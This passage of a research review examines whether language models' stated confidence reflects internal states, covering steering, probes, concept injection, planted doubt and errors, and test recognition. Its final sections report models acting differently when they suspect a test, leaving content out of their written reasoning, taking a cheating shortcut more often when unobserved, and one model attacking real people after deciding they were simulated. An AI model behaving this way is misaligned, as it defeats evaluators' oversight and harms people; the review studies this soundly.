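| Stopped the final colon from reading the line break, in a shorter prompt | About 21% of reports changed |
| Stopped the final colon from reading the question and answer | About 10% changed, no more than in a control |

The swap is the most convincing of these because swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The line break therefore seems to carry confidence itself, not just some trace of the answer.

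The information can also take other routes, however. In the longer prompt, cutting the direct link from the final colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of reports changed. When they restored access for the line break alone, 40% still changed, so the line break made up for less than half of the loss. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, averaging out the line break made no difference, perhaps because the model's written reasoning also carried the information.

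The stored value reflects more than how fluently the model produced the answer. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. But the additional information didn't make the report more accurate. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

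The abstention study steered Gemma at the colon before the answer, the same position where steering failed to change stated confidence in the other study. The comparison is loose because one study used four-option questions and the other used free answers. Still, an evaluator who raised Gemma's "internal confidence" at that colon might change its behavior without changing the confidence it states. Calling a report faithful assumes that there is one internal confidence for it to match, and Gemma may have several that only partly agree.

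### The directions for stated confidence and for accuracy

A model might also have a good internal estimate of its accuracy that it doesn't use when reporting its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would get each question right in 50 attempts, using activations from prompts that only asked for an answer. They trained another to predict the model's confidence rating, using activations from prompts that only asked for that rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

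Each probe has a direction along which its prediction rises fastest. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions would give roughly the same result, since almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

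Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has internal information about when it is likely to be wrong but does not report it. The evidence that accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions is fairly strong. They also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found them almost as far apart as random sets. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the stated-confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power.

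However, signals with separate directions can rise and fall together. Height and weight can change independently, for example, but taller people tend to be heavier. In Qwen, the strongest correlation between combinations of the accuracy directions and combinations of the confidence directions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. This link is weak, but someone who saw a cosine near zero might expect no link.

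The answer also depends on how one finds the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between group averages instead of probes, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with a rating-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. They call this a "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But the rating comes before the solution in the combined prompt, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has started reasoning. The reasoning itself therefore can't be the cause, though being about to solve a problem may change how the model represents confidence.

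They then used the accuracy probe, which estimates the model's chance of being right, to correct the reports. For each question, they steered the model until its stated confidence was close to the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, the calibration error fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. This could be useful, but the stated confidence then follows the probe's estimate. It will be accurate for an open conjecture only if the probe is, and the researchers trained the probe on problems with known answers.

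### Vectors made from the reports they test

All three studies made steering vectors from groups that differed in the behaviour they went on to measure, or in something close to it.

| Study | What separated the two groups | Largest push, relative to the length of the activations | What the push changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues on abstention | How close the model was to abstaining | 6% | Abstention, from 66.5% to 7.0% |
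| Kumaran and colleagues on stated confidence | Stated confidence | 15% in the main tests | Stated confidence |
| Miao and Ungar | Stated confidence under different instructions | 75% in the main tests | Stated confidence, for example from 18% to 86% for Llama on mathematics |

This kind of experiment can be circular. Suppose a researcher collects the activations that precede high ratings, subtracts those that precede low ratings, and finds that adding the difference to the model's activations raises its ratings. This shows that the difference contains something that causes high ratings, which could be internal confidence or a tendency to write large numbers.

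The problem is clearest for Miao and Ungar. They used eleven versions of the prompt to get a wide range of confidence ratings on each question, and most versions told the model how confident to be. One told it to assume it was probably wrong and to give most problems a confidence below 20. They then compared the high and low ratings for the same question. This rules out differences in difficulty or topic, but the model's ability to answer is also the same in both groups, and the main difference is the instruction. A model whose stated confidence depended only on how cautiously the prompt was worded would pass this test perfectly, even though its reports would be worthless.

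A vector they made from mathematics questions also moved ratings on general knowledge, so it isn't specific to mathematics. But the reports were still numbers from 0 to 100, so we can't tell whether the vector changes the model's confidence or only the number it reports.

The study of stated confidence has a better defence, because its vector worked at a point where the model hadn't yet read the request for a rating. The vector can't simply be a plan to write "Almost certain" if nothing has called for those words. (The prompt does begin by announcing that the model will see its own earlier answer, so it might expect some kind of evaluation.)

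Deriving a vector from one report format and testing it on another gives a stronger check. The features that Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified in Qwen3-4B changed the model's wording but almost never its numerical score. If they had both derived and tested a vector on the scores, they might well have concluded that the scores were faithful.

An evaluator could avoid this circularity by defining the two groups without using any report, for example by how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If the resulting vector changed both the consistency of the answers and the stated confidence, that would be good evidence that the report depends on internal confidence. If it changed only the consistency, the report would be unfaithful. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention vector is fairly close to this, since they derived it without using stated confidence, but they didn't test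 its effect on reports.

### Concept injection

Steering can also test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models this way, using ordinary concepts instead of confidence. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a prompt asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for other words.

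In the test prompt, a researcher tells the model that they may inject thoughts into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The researcher injects a concept on some trials and nothing on sham trials. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, affirms that there is an injected thought, and names it correctly. It must also report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that the model can't work out the answer by reading its own output.

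Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 sham trials it never claimed to detect anything, which suggests a false alarm rate of at most about 3%. Failures took several forms. With weak injections the model usually noticed nothing, and with very strong ones it rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. In one case it denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm, when "ocean" was the injected word. (These were 2025 models, so the rates may be different in newer ones.)

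A 20% success rate would be poor for an instrument, but it is meaningful here because the real and sham trials used the same prompt and differed only inside the model.

Lindsey also tested a report that didn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked if it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting another word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have the same effect. So the model's account seems to depend on its earlier internal state, and this dependence led it to give a false account when Lindsey planted that state.

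### Noticing an oddity

A model might be able to detect that its activations are unusual without identifying what they represent. That would be enough to detect an injected thought, but a confidence report requires more, because the model would have to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%, and neither level is unusual.

Ferrara traces this objection to Singh and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input. Lindsey also thinks a mechanism that detects anomalies could explain the results. Such a mechanism could even account for a model naming the concept correctly, because once the model has noticed something odd, the injection itself will push it to talk about bread.

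Lindsey's results with meaningless vectors also support this. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors on 9 of 100 trials, but only at a much higher strength. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as normal ones at the right strength. The words the model then reported detecting followed no clear pattern, so it was probably detecting a disturbance and making up the content. Ferrara adds that a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so comparing vectors of equal length can overstate how special the meaningful ones are.

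Ferrara distinguishes two ways an altered state can affect a report. In "first-order leakage", the alteration directly makes some words more likely, just as it might spoil an arithmetic answer. In "second-order access", another part of the model reads the altered state and the report represents it. Ferrara's eight open models showed no sign of either when asked whether something had changed. But after special training, one of them correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, using alterations that weren't in its training. A model's failure to report a change therefore doesn't show that it couldn't learn to.

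Two other studies from 2026 make the oddity explanation less satisfying. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. By default, the injection barely raised the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

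They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. With the best prompt, the activations near the end of the network indicated the right concept 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A model that noticed only that something was odd couldn't do this. The result might still be leakage, since injecting "death" could simply make the word "death" stand out in a list.

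Detection also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The explanation that helped this model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could easily have missed the ability or overrated it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell where a concept was injected. The researchers give a model a prompt listing ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label or answer "none". This avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, where an injection can make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. Three open models found the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length, the results were below chance. The models'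 success rates are for the 300 concepts that each had located best in earlier tests, so they overstate how well a model would do on an arbitrary concept.

Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the gate heads could make the model answer "none" even when the router heads still carried the location. This is an example of a model containing information that its report omits.

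They argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. That definition seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle much about confidence, because the task only requires a model to locate the change without identifying what it means. A model could locate every injection correctly and still be unable to report how sure it is of an answer.

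### Injected and natural confidence

A report that follows injected confidence perfectly might still not follow natural confidence. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this in their study of stated confidence by comparing steered activations with the ordinary variation between questions. At the line break, activations for two different questions had a cosine of at least 0.998 in about 95% of pairs. Steering at the lower of their two main strengths gave a cosine of 0.999 with the original activations, within the natural range. At the higher strength the cosine was between 0.992 and 0.994, a turn of 6 to 7 degrees, whereas natural pairs rarely differ by more than 4 degrees. Kumaran and colleagues describe all of these values as within the natural range, which is wrong for the higher strength.

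Miao and Ungar changed the activations much more. Adding a vector 75% as long as the activations turns them by about 37 degrees if the vector is at right angles to them, and they tried vectors up to twice as long as the activations to correct the reports. They don't compare the altered activations with natural ones. How much activations naturally vary depends on the layer and model, but states like these seem unlikely to come up in ordinary use.

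A small push can also be unnatural if it produces a combination of activations that no real question would. The swap experiment is more reassuring because its activations came from a real question about which the model was actually more confident or less confident. The swap still created an artificial combination, because it placed those activations alongside the text of a different question.

Vitamin D laboratories faced a similar problem and needed to know whether two methods kept the same relationship on spiked and natural samples. The abstention study includes something like this comparison. It measures policy by comparing how often steered and unsteered models abstain at the same level of confidence. By this measure, even the strongest steering changed the probability of abstaining by less than one percentage point on average. However, confidence and abstention were both derived from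 the same five probabilities, so they could hardly have diverged.

A better test would also measure the model's confidence separately from its report, for example by how often it repeats the same answer. Suppose that on ordinary questions where the model states 80% confidence, it gives the same answer in about 75% of repeated attempts. An evaluator then takes a question where its answers agree only 40% of the time and steers the model until it states 80% there too. If agreement rises to about 75%, the injected state resembles natural confidence in at least this respect. If agreement stays at 40%, the steering has changed the report but not the rest of the model's uncertainty.

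The evaluator would also need to inject an unrelated concept that disturbs the model about as much as steering its confidence does. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts such as "love", the model's answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. One of Ferrara's models stated lower confidence after an alteration that had nothing to do with confidence. So a drop in stated confidence after steering could be a reaction to the disturbance, though a rise is harder to explain this way.

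At modest strengths, then, injected confidence probably resembles natural confidence well enough to show that Gemma's reports can depend on its internal confidence. But steering adds that confidence directly, whereas a model considering an open conjecture has to form its confidence from the conjecture and whatever it knows about it.

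## Low confidence scores written into a model's reasoning

An evaluator can also plant doubt without editing a model's activations, by writing a low confidence score into its reasoning. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, did this at the steps where models had made mistakes, after recording the models' own confidence at those steps. The study therefore shows how the same models respond to planted doubt and to real error on the same problems.

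### Locating the models' own errors

Theron had four open models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, the model wrote, as percentages, how likely that step was to be correct and how likely everything so far was to be correct (its "on-track" confidence). The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of several hundred grade-school and competition problems eight times, for 15,200 attempts in all.

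The analysis covers only contested problems, those that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its valid attempts. A failure on one of these is probably a slip, since the model can sometimes solve the problem. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read each attempt alongside a reference solution, with the confidence scores removed, and identified the earliest wrong step. It located an error in 2,017 attempts and none in 1,821.

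Theron first tried the judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error. It picked the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and cleared 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron also checked 30 of the study's own attempts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed on the exact step in 28. (All 30 came from Qwen and Llama and had wrong final answers, so this check can't show how often the judge finds errors in sound work.)

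### Confidence at the first error

| Model | Errors located | Mean on-track confidence at first error | Confidence fell 10+ points at the error | Same fall at comparable sound steps | AUROC within step position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 489 | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama | 701 | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral | 761 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

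The models' confidence barely changed when they made errors. Llama's confidence did fall noticeably about twice as often at errors as at sound steps, but more than 91% of its errors came with no noticeable fall.

The AUROC measures whether on-track confidence is lower once an attempt contains an error. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so the step number alone scores 0.69 to 0.74. Theron removed this advantage by comparing only steps with the same number, which left scores between 0.500 and 0.561, at or near chance. The low scores are unlikely to result from the judge marking the wrong step as the error, because average confidence was just as high on the steps before and after the marked one.

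The scores are also arithmetically inconsistent. If a model gives each of five steps a 95% chance of being correct, assuming the earlier ones are, its on-track confidence after the fifth should be 0.95⁵, or 77%. At the first error, Qwen's on-track confidence averaged 9.2 points higher than its step scores implied. All four models usually gave the same number for both the step score and on-track confidence.

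### Planting doubt at the error

For the second half of the study, Theron cut attempts off just after the wrong step and made five versions of what came next. One kept the model's own scores, three replaced both scores with 95%, 50% or 10%, and the fifth kept the model's scores but added a sentence warning that the step seemed to contain an error. The model continued each version eight times. Theron then repeated everything with a prompt that also told the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever its on-track confidence was below 50%. This produced 27,568 continuations, including a smaller set that started from correct steps.

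The table shows how often continuations from a wrong step reached the right answer. The extra rule applies only in the last column.

| Model | Own scores | 95% written in | 10% written in | Warning sentence | 10% with extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Mistral | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
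| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 38.5% |

Without the rule, the correction rate was 3.7 to 22.5 points higher with a 10% score than with a 95% score. Both versions have the same format, so the models must be responding to the number and not just to the fact that the score was altered. But most of them didn't respond to its exact size, since only Llama corrected clearly more errors at 10% than at 50%.

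Phi-4 seems to react to any confidence score that differs from its usual near-100%. With its own scores, 0.5% of its continuations contained words such as "wait" or "mistake". When 95% was written in instead, 20.5% of continuations did, but the model corrected no more errors than it had with its own scores.

### Planting doubt where nothing was wrong

These models often abandoned correct work when a step had a low confidence score. A model that uses doubt well should recheck the step, find nothing wrong and carry on. Without the extra rule, giving a correct step a score of 10% rather than 95% lowered the share of right answers by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen, 7.6 for Mistral, 13.0 for Llama and 18.1 for Phi-4. The largest loss was 22.8 points, from 76.2% to 53.4%, for Llama with the rule.

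With a 10% score and the extra rule, Llama used words of reconsideration in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from correct ones. Phi-4's rate was 83.5% in both cases, and the rates for Qwen and Mistral differed by about five or six points. Whether a model reconsidered therefore depended heavily on the score and very little on whether the step was wrong.

Theron works out how accurate an outside monitor would have to be for planted doubt to help overall. Let $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ be the gain when the flagged step is wrong, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss when it is correct, and $\pi$ the share of flags that are right. The expected change is $\pi\Delta_{\text{err}} - (1-\pi)\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, which is positive when

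$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama with the rule, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. Qwen needs only 28% and Mistral 81%. (Phi-4's figure of 20.5% rests on very few problems.)

Drops in Llama's own confidence would be a poor monitor by this standard. Suppose one step in ten is a first error. Among 1,000 steps, Llama's confidence would drop noticeably at about 9 of the 100 errors and 37 of the 900 sound steps, so only about 19% of the drops would occur at errors.

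### Monitoring and control

Psychologists distinguish between monitoring, which is judging how one's own thinking is going, and control, which is changing one's approach in response. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) takes this distinction from Nelson and Narens (1990) and builds a test for language models around it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) classifies noticing an error as monitoring and correcting it as control.

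In these terms, Theron's models have some control and almost no monitoring. If an evaluator writes "10%" into a model's reasoning and the model reconsiders, this shows that the model acts on doubt, but not that it would have any doubt of its own. Similarly, a heating system that starts whenever someone types in a low temperature may still have a broken thermometer. When a model works on an open conjecture, no one is there to insert a low score, so any doubt has to come from the model itself.

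All four models in the study are small by 2026 standards, and none has the long built-in reasoning of newer ones. Theron used only mathematics problems and one format for the scores, and Phi-4 had only 25 contested problems. Using only contested problems also excludes those that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, where confidence would be easiest to get right. Writing a percentage after every line may just encourage a model to repeat itself.

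Theron offers three possible explanations for the missing doubt. The model may be committed to what it has just written, it may be unable to check the step, or it may have an internal sign of trouble that the percentages don't reflect. Asking each model to rate its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study doesn't include that test.

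The last explanation has some support. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished a 3-billion-parameter model's right solutions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones. Yuan and colleagues call this hidden awareness of error, but the probe may partly be detecting which problems are hard. When they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the gap in probe scores was moderate in three models and slight in a fourth. In a small reasoning model the gap was reversed, though on only 14 problems.

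Other work suggests that models tend to commit to what they have already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models can often check the step when prompted. Theron's results on correct steps raise the question of how much sound reasoning the same word would disrupt.

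### Planted errors and natural errors

An evaluator could plant a mistake instead of a score and see whether the model detects it. This tests monitoring, but planted mistakes seem easier to detect than natural ones.

The cleanest comparison of planted and natural errors comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three very small models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions with planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in either a planted error or a natural one, made by a twin model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones.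 Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40%.

The planted errors were not obviously artificial. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues' error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The difference may lie in where the errors fall. A planted error usually lands on a step that the model would have got right, so it conflicts with what the model would have written. A natural error lands where the model's own calculation tends to go wrong, and repeating that calculation won't expose it. The same wrong line can therefore be easy to catch in one place and very hard to catch in another. This is a failure of commutability, and inspecting the line itself would not reveal it.

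Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning for grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning still ended at a wrong result but the model then gave the right final answer. When the reasoning went wrong without a planted error, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time (calculated from their figures). Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since the problems where a model's reasoning goes wrong without a planted error are harder for it. The comparison also leaves out any natural errors that the models caught while still reasoning.

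*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called d′, which is zero if the model can't tell them apart. The score was 1.78 for the model's own wrong answers and between 2.57 and 5.08 for wrong answers that the researchers supplied.

Detecting a planted error also doesn't establish whether it will affect the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) altered earlier results in chains of arithmetic. Probes detected the alterations with AUROCs above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

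### Larger reasoning models

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, often with phrases like "wait, let me check". Many cope well with mistakes planted in these notes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps into the notes of nine such models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, and the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found that planted arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% but harmed large ones much less.

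Models expressed more doubt just after the insertions. This seems to reflect monitoring, but some of the doubt may be a reaction to unfamiliar writing, which a model's own errors would not provoke. Von Recum and colleagues also saw doubt after inserting a correct step written by another model. One model replied "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. Without steering, much of the models' checking changed nothing. In 84% to 89% of attempts, the model proposed only one answer, though it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. Many of those answers were presumably right, so this doesn't prove that the models missed errors. Stated confidence after a proposal correlated only weakly with whether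 the model stopped there (0.15, when the data allowed at most 0.59). Yet activation steering toward low confidence made a word like "Wait" 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next. Theron's finding about control therefore seems to extend to larger reasoning models.

When models change course by themselves, they are often less accurate. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million attempts and found them in about 6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was right 28% of the time when it changed strategy and 66% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the figures were 20% and 54%, although a separate test found almost no such changes in that model. Hard problems prompt more changes, which explains some of the difference, but even on the same problems the smallest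 model was about eight points less accurate when it changed strategy. Asking that model to reconsider in a second attempt raised its accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, so doubt from outside was more useful than the model's own, as in Theron's study.

Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the reporting problem either. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of each reasoning step with three estimates of internal confidence, in models with up to 671 billion parameters. The match was poor, and training a model to reason did not by itself improve it. QwQ-32B's wording did become less decisive on a harder exam, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, its steps averaged 0.75 for decisiveness on an olympiad-level exam where it got 87% right, and 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 11%.

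The available evidence on the strongest models concerns finding errors in finished work. Von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of faulty solutions across five kinds of puzzle, while the older GPT-4 did so in 17% to 62%. Finding errors in long tasks is much harder. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the step where an AI agent's long run had gone wrong. None did well across all kinds of task, and on software engineering two large open models named the exact step less than 20% of the time. They were far better at judging whether a run had failed.

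None of these studies records the confidence a frontier model states at its own first error. Theron's method would work on such a model, but it needs problems the model sometimes gets wrong. It also needs a judge that can reliably find the faulty step, and for long tasks such judges may be as scarce as good monitors.

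## Whether the test is recognised

Planted difficulty can also mislead an evaluator if the model recognises it as a test and answers differently as a result. Laboratories have the same problem with their staff. They regularly take proficiency tests, in which someone sends them samples with known contents and marks the results. Analysts know which samples belong to an open test, whereas the samples in a blind test look like ordinary work.

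### Open and disguised samples

In a study published in 1985, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent urine samples with known contents to 13 drug-testing laboratories through the methadone clinics they served, so the laboratories took them for patients' samples. Depending on the laboratory, they missed barbiturates in 11% to 94% of the samples that contained them, amphetamines in 19% to 100%, and morphine in 5% to 100%. The CDC concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

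An open test therefore shows what a laboratory can do when it is trying hard, but a clinic needs to know how it normally performs. Extra care may not explain the whole difference, because a disguised sample also passes through the clinic's storage and paperwork, where errors can occur before an analyst sees it. Forensic scientists see this wider coverage as an advantage of blind tests. *Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination* notes that open tests are a limited check on the whole process, from the arrival of evidence to the final report.

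### The Houston programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has made blind tests routine. It started with its toxicology section in September 2015 and had added firearms and controlled substances by that December (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). A year later, it announced that analysts in five sections no longer knew whether a given case was real (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

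The centre's quality division makes the samples, so it knows the right answers. Before starting, it studied how each section receives evidence and works through a case, so the mock cases could follow the same route. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 blind samples, and the sections completed 901 of them. Analysts recognised 51 of the samples (about 5%) as tests.

That is a low rate, but it may be an underestimate, since an analyst who suspected a sample and kept quiet would not be counted. A chemically ordinary sample could also arouse suspicion through its packaging or paperwork, and perhaps even through the choice of contents. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 had been prepared at one of five concentrations between 0.08 and 0.25 g/100 mL. An analyst who kept getting the same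 five readings could in principle start to suspect that the samples were tests.

The firearms results are the most relevant to confidence. Examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases in 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, and none of their results was unsatisfactory. But where the right answer was definitely "same gun" or "different gun", they called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive, which is the closest a firearms examiner comes to abstaining. Finding out whether the same examiners would do this as often in an open test would require giving them the same evidence in both blind and open tests.

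Disguising a sample also doesn't change its chemistry. The blood alcohol samples were still spiked, and an instrument can misread a spiked sample, as some vitamin D assays did, however well the paperwork imitates a real case. A laboratory can treat the instrument and the analyst as separate problems, but a language model is both, so an evaluator has to worry about both at once.

### How often models suspect a test

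Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a document describing its tests of the model. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the model's internal activations during automated audits of its behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for the model's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness seemed to shape at least one of the model's choices. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

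The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a much higher rate using a looser standard. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this figure to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The two rates don't conflict, because the tests were different and a model may consider whether it is being tested in nearly every run but act on that thought in fewer than half.

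Both figures come from alignment tests, which look for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and neither measures how a model reports its confidence. The rate could be lower on confidence tests, which have no staged temptations to arouse suspicion. It could also be higher, because a four-option question followed by a request for a percentage looks more like a benchmark than something a user would type.

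Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions either. Anthropic described test awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". 凤凰网 also reports AISI's finding that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. A count of phrases such as "this may be a test" could therefore be too low, like Houston's count of discovered samples.

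A model can also suspect a test where there isn't one, and the suspicion it writes down may not be what drives its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its evaluation. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people.

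The suspicion rate in ordinary use is therefore just as important as the rate in tests. Let $h$ be the share of test questions on which a model suspects a test, $f$ the share of ordinary questions on which it does, and $E$ the change in its stated confidence when it suspects one. If $E$ is the same in both settings, suspicion makes average confidence in the test differ from average confidence in use by

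$$(h - f)\,E$$

Suppose suspicion lowers confidence by 20 points and $h$ is 0.96. If the model suspects a test on 5% of ordinary questions, the test understates its usual confidence by 18.2 points. If it suspects a test on 90% of them, the difference is only 1.2 points, because it is suspicious almost as often on ordinary questions as on the test. AISI's 96% is a value of $h$ for one test, and we would also need $f$ and $E$ to work out how misleading that test was.

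This is close to cheema's complaint that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but says almost nothing about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic permits its models to notice tests but asks them to behave the same way regardless. If they do, $E$ in the formula is zero and the other two numbers no longer matter.

### Responding to the question or to the examiner

One way a model can fail a planted test of confidence is by learning that a certain kind of question calls for a low number. The stronger models in ConfidenceBench seemed to do this with questions about unknowable facts. A model can do this without a motive or any belief about who is asking, so it would presumably give the same number to a customer who asked that kind of question.

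The model may instead adapt to the examiner, reporting a different confidence on the same question when someone seems to be assessing the answer. Disguising the test helps with this, but it doesn't remove cues in the question itself. Rewriting the question to remove the cues of construction discussed earlier helps with those, but the model can still adapt its report if the test format is obvious.

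The most direct recent evidence of adaptation concerns cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result bears on both.

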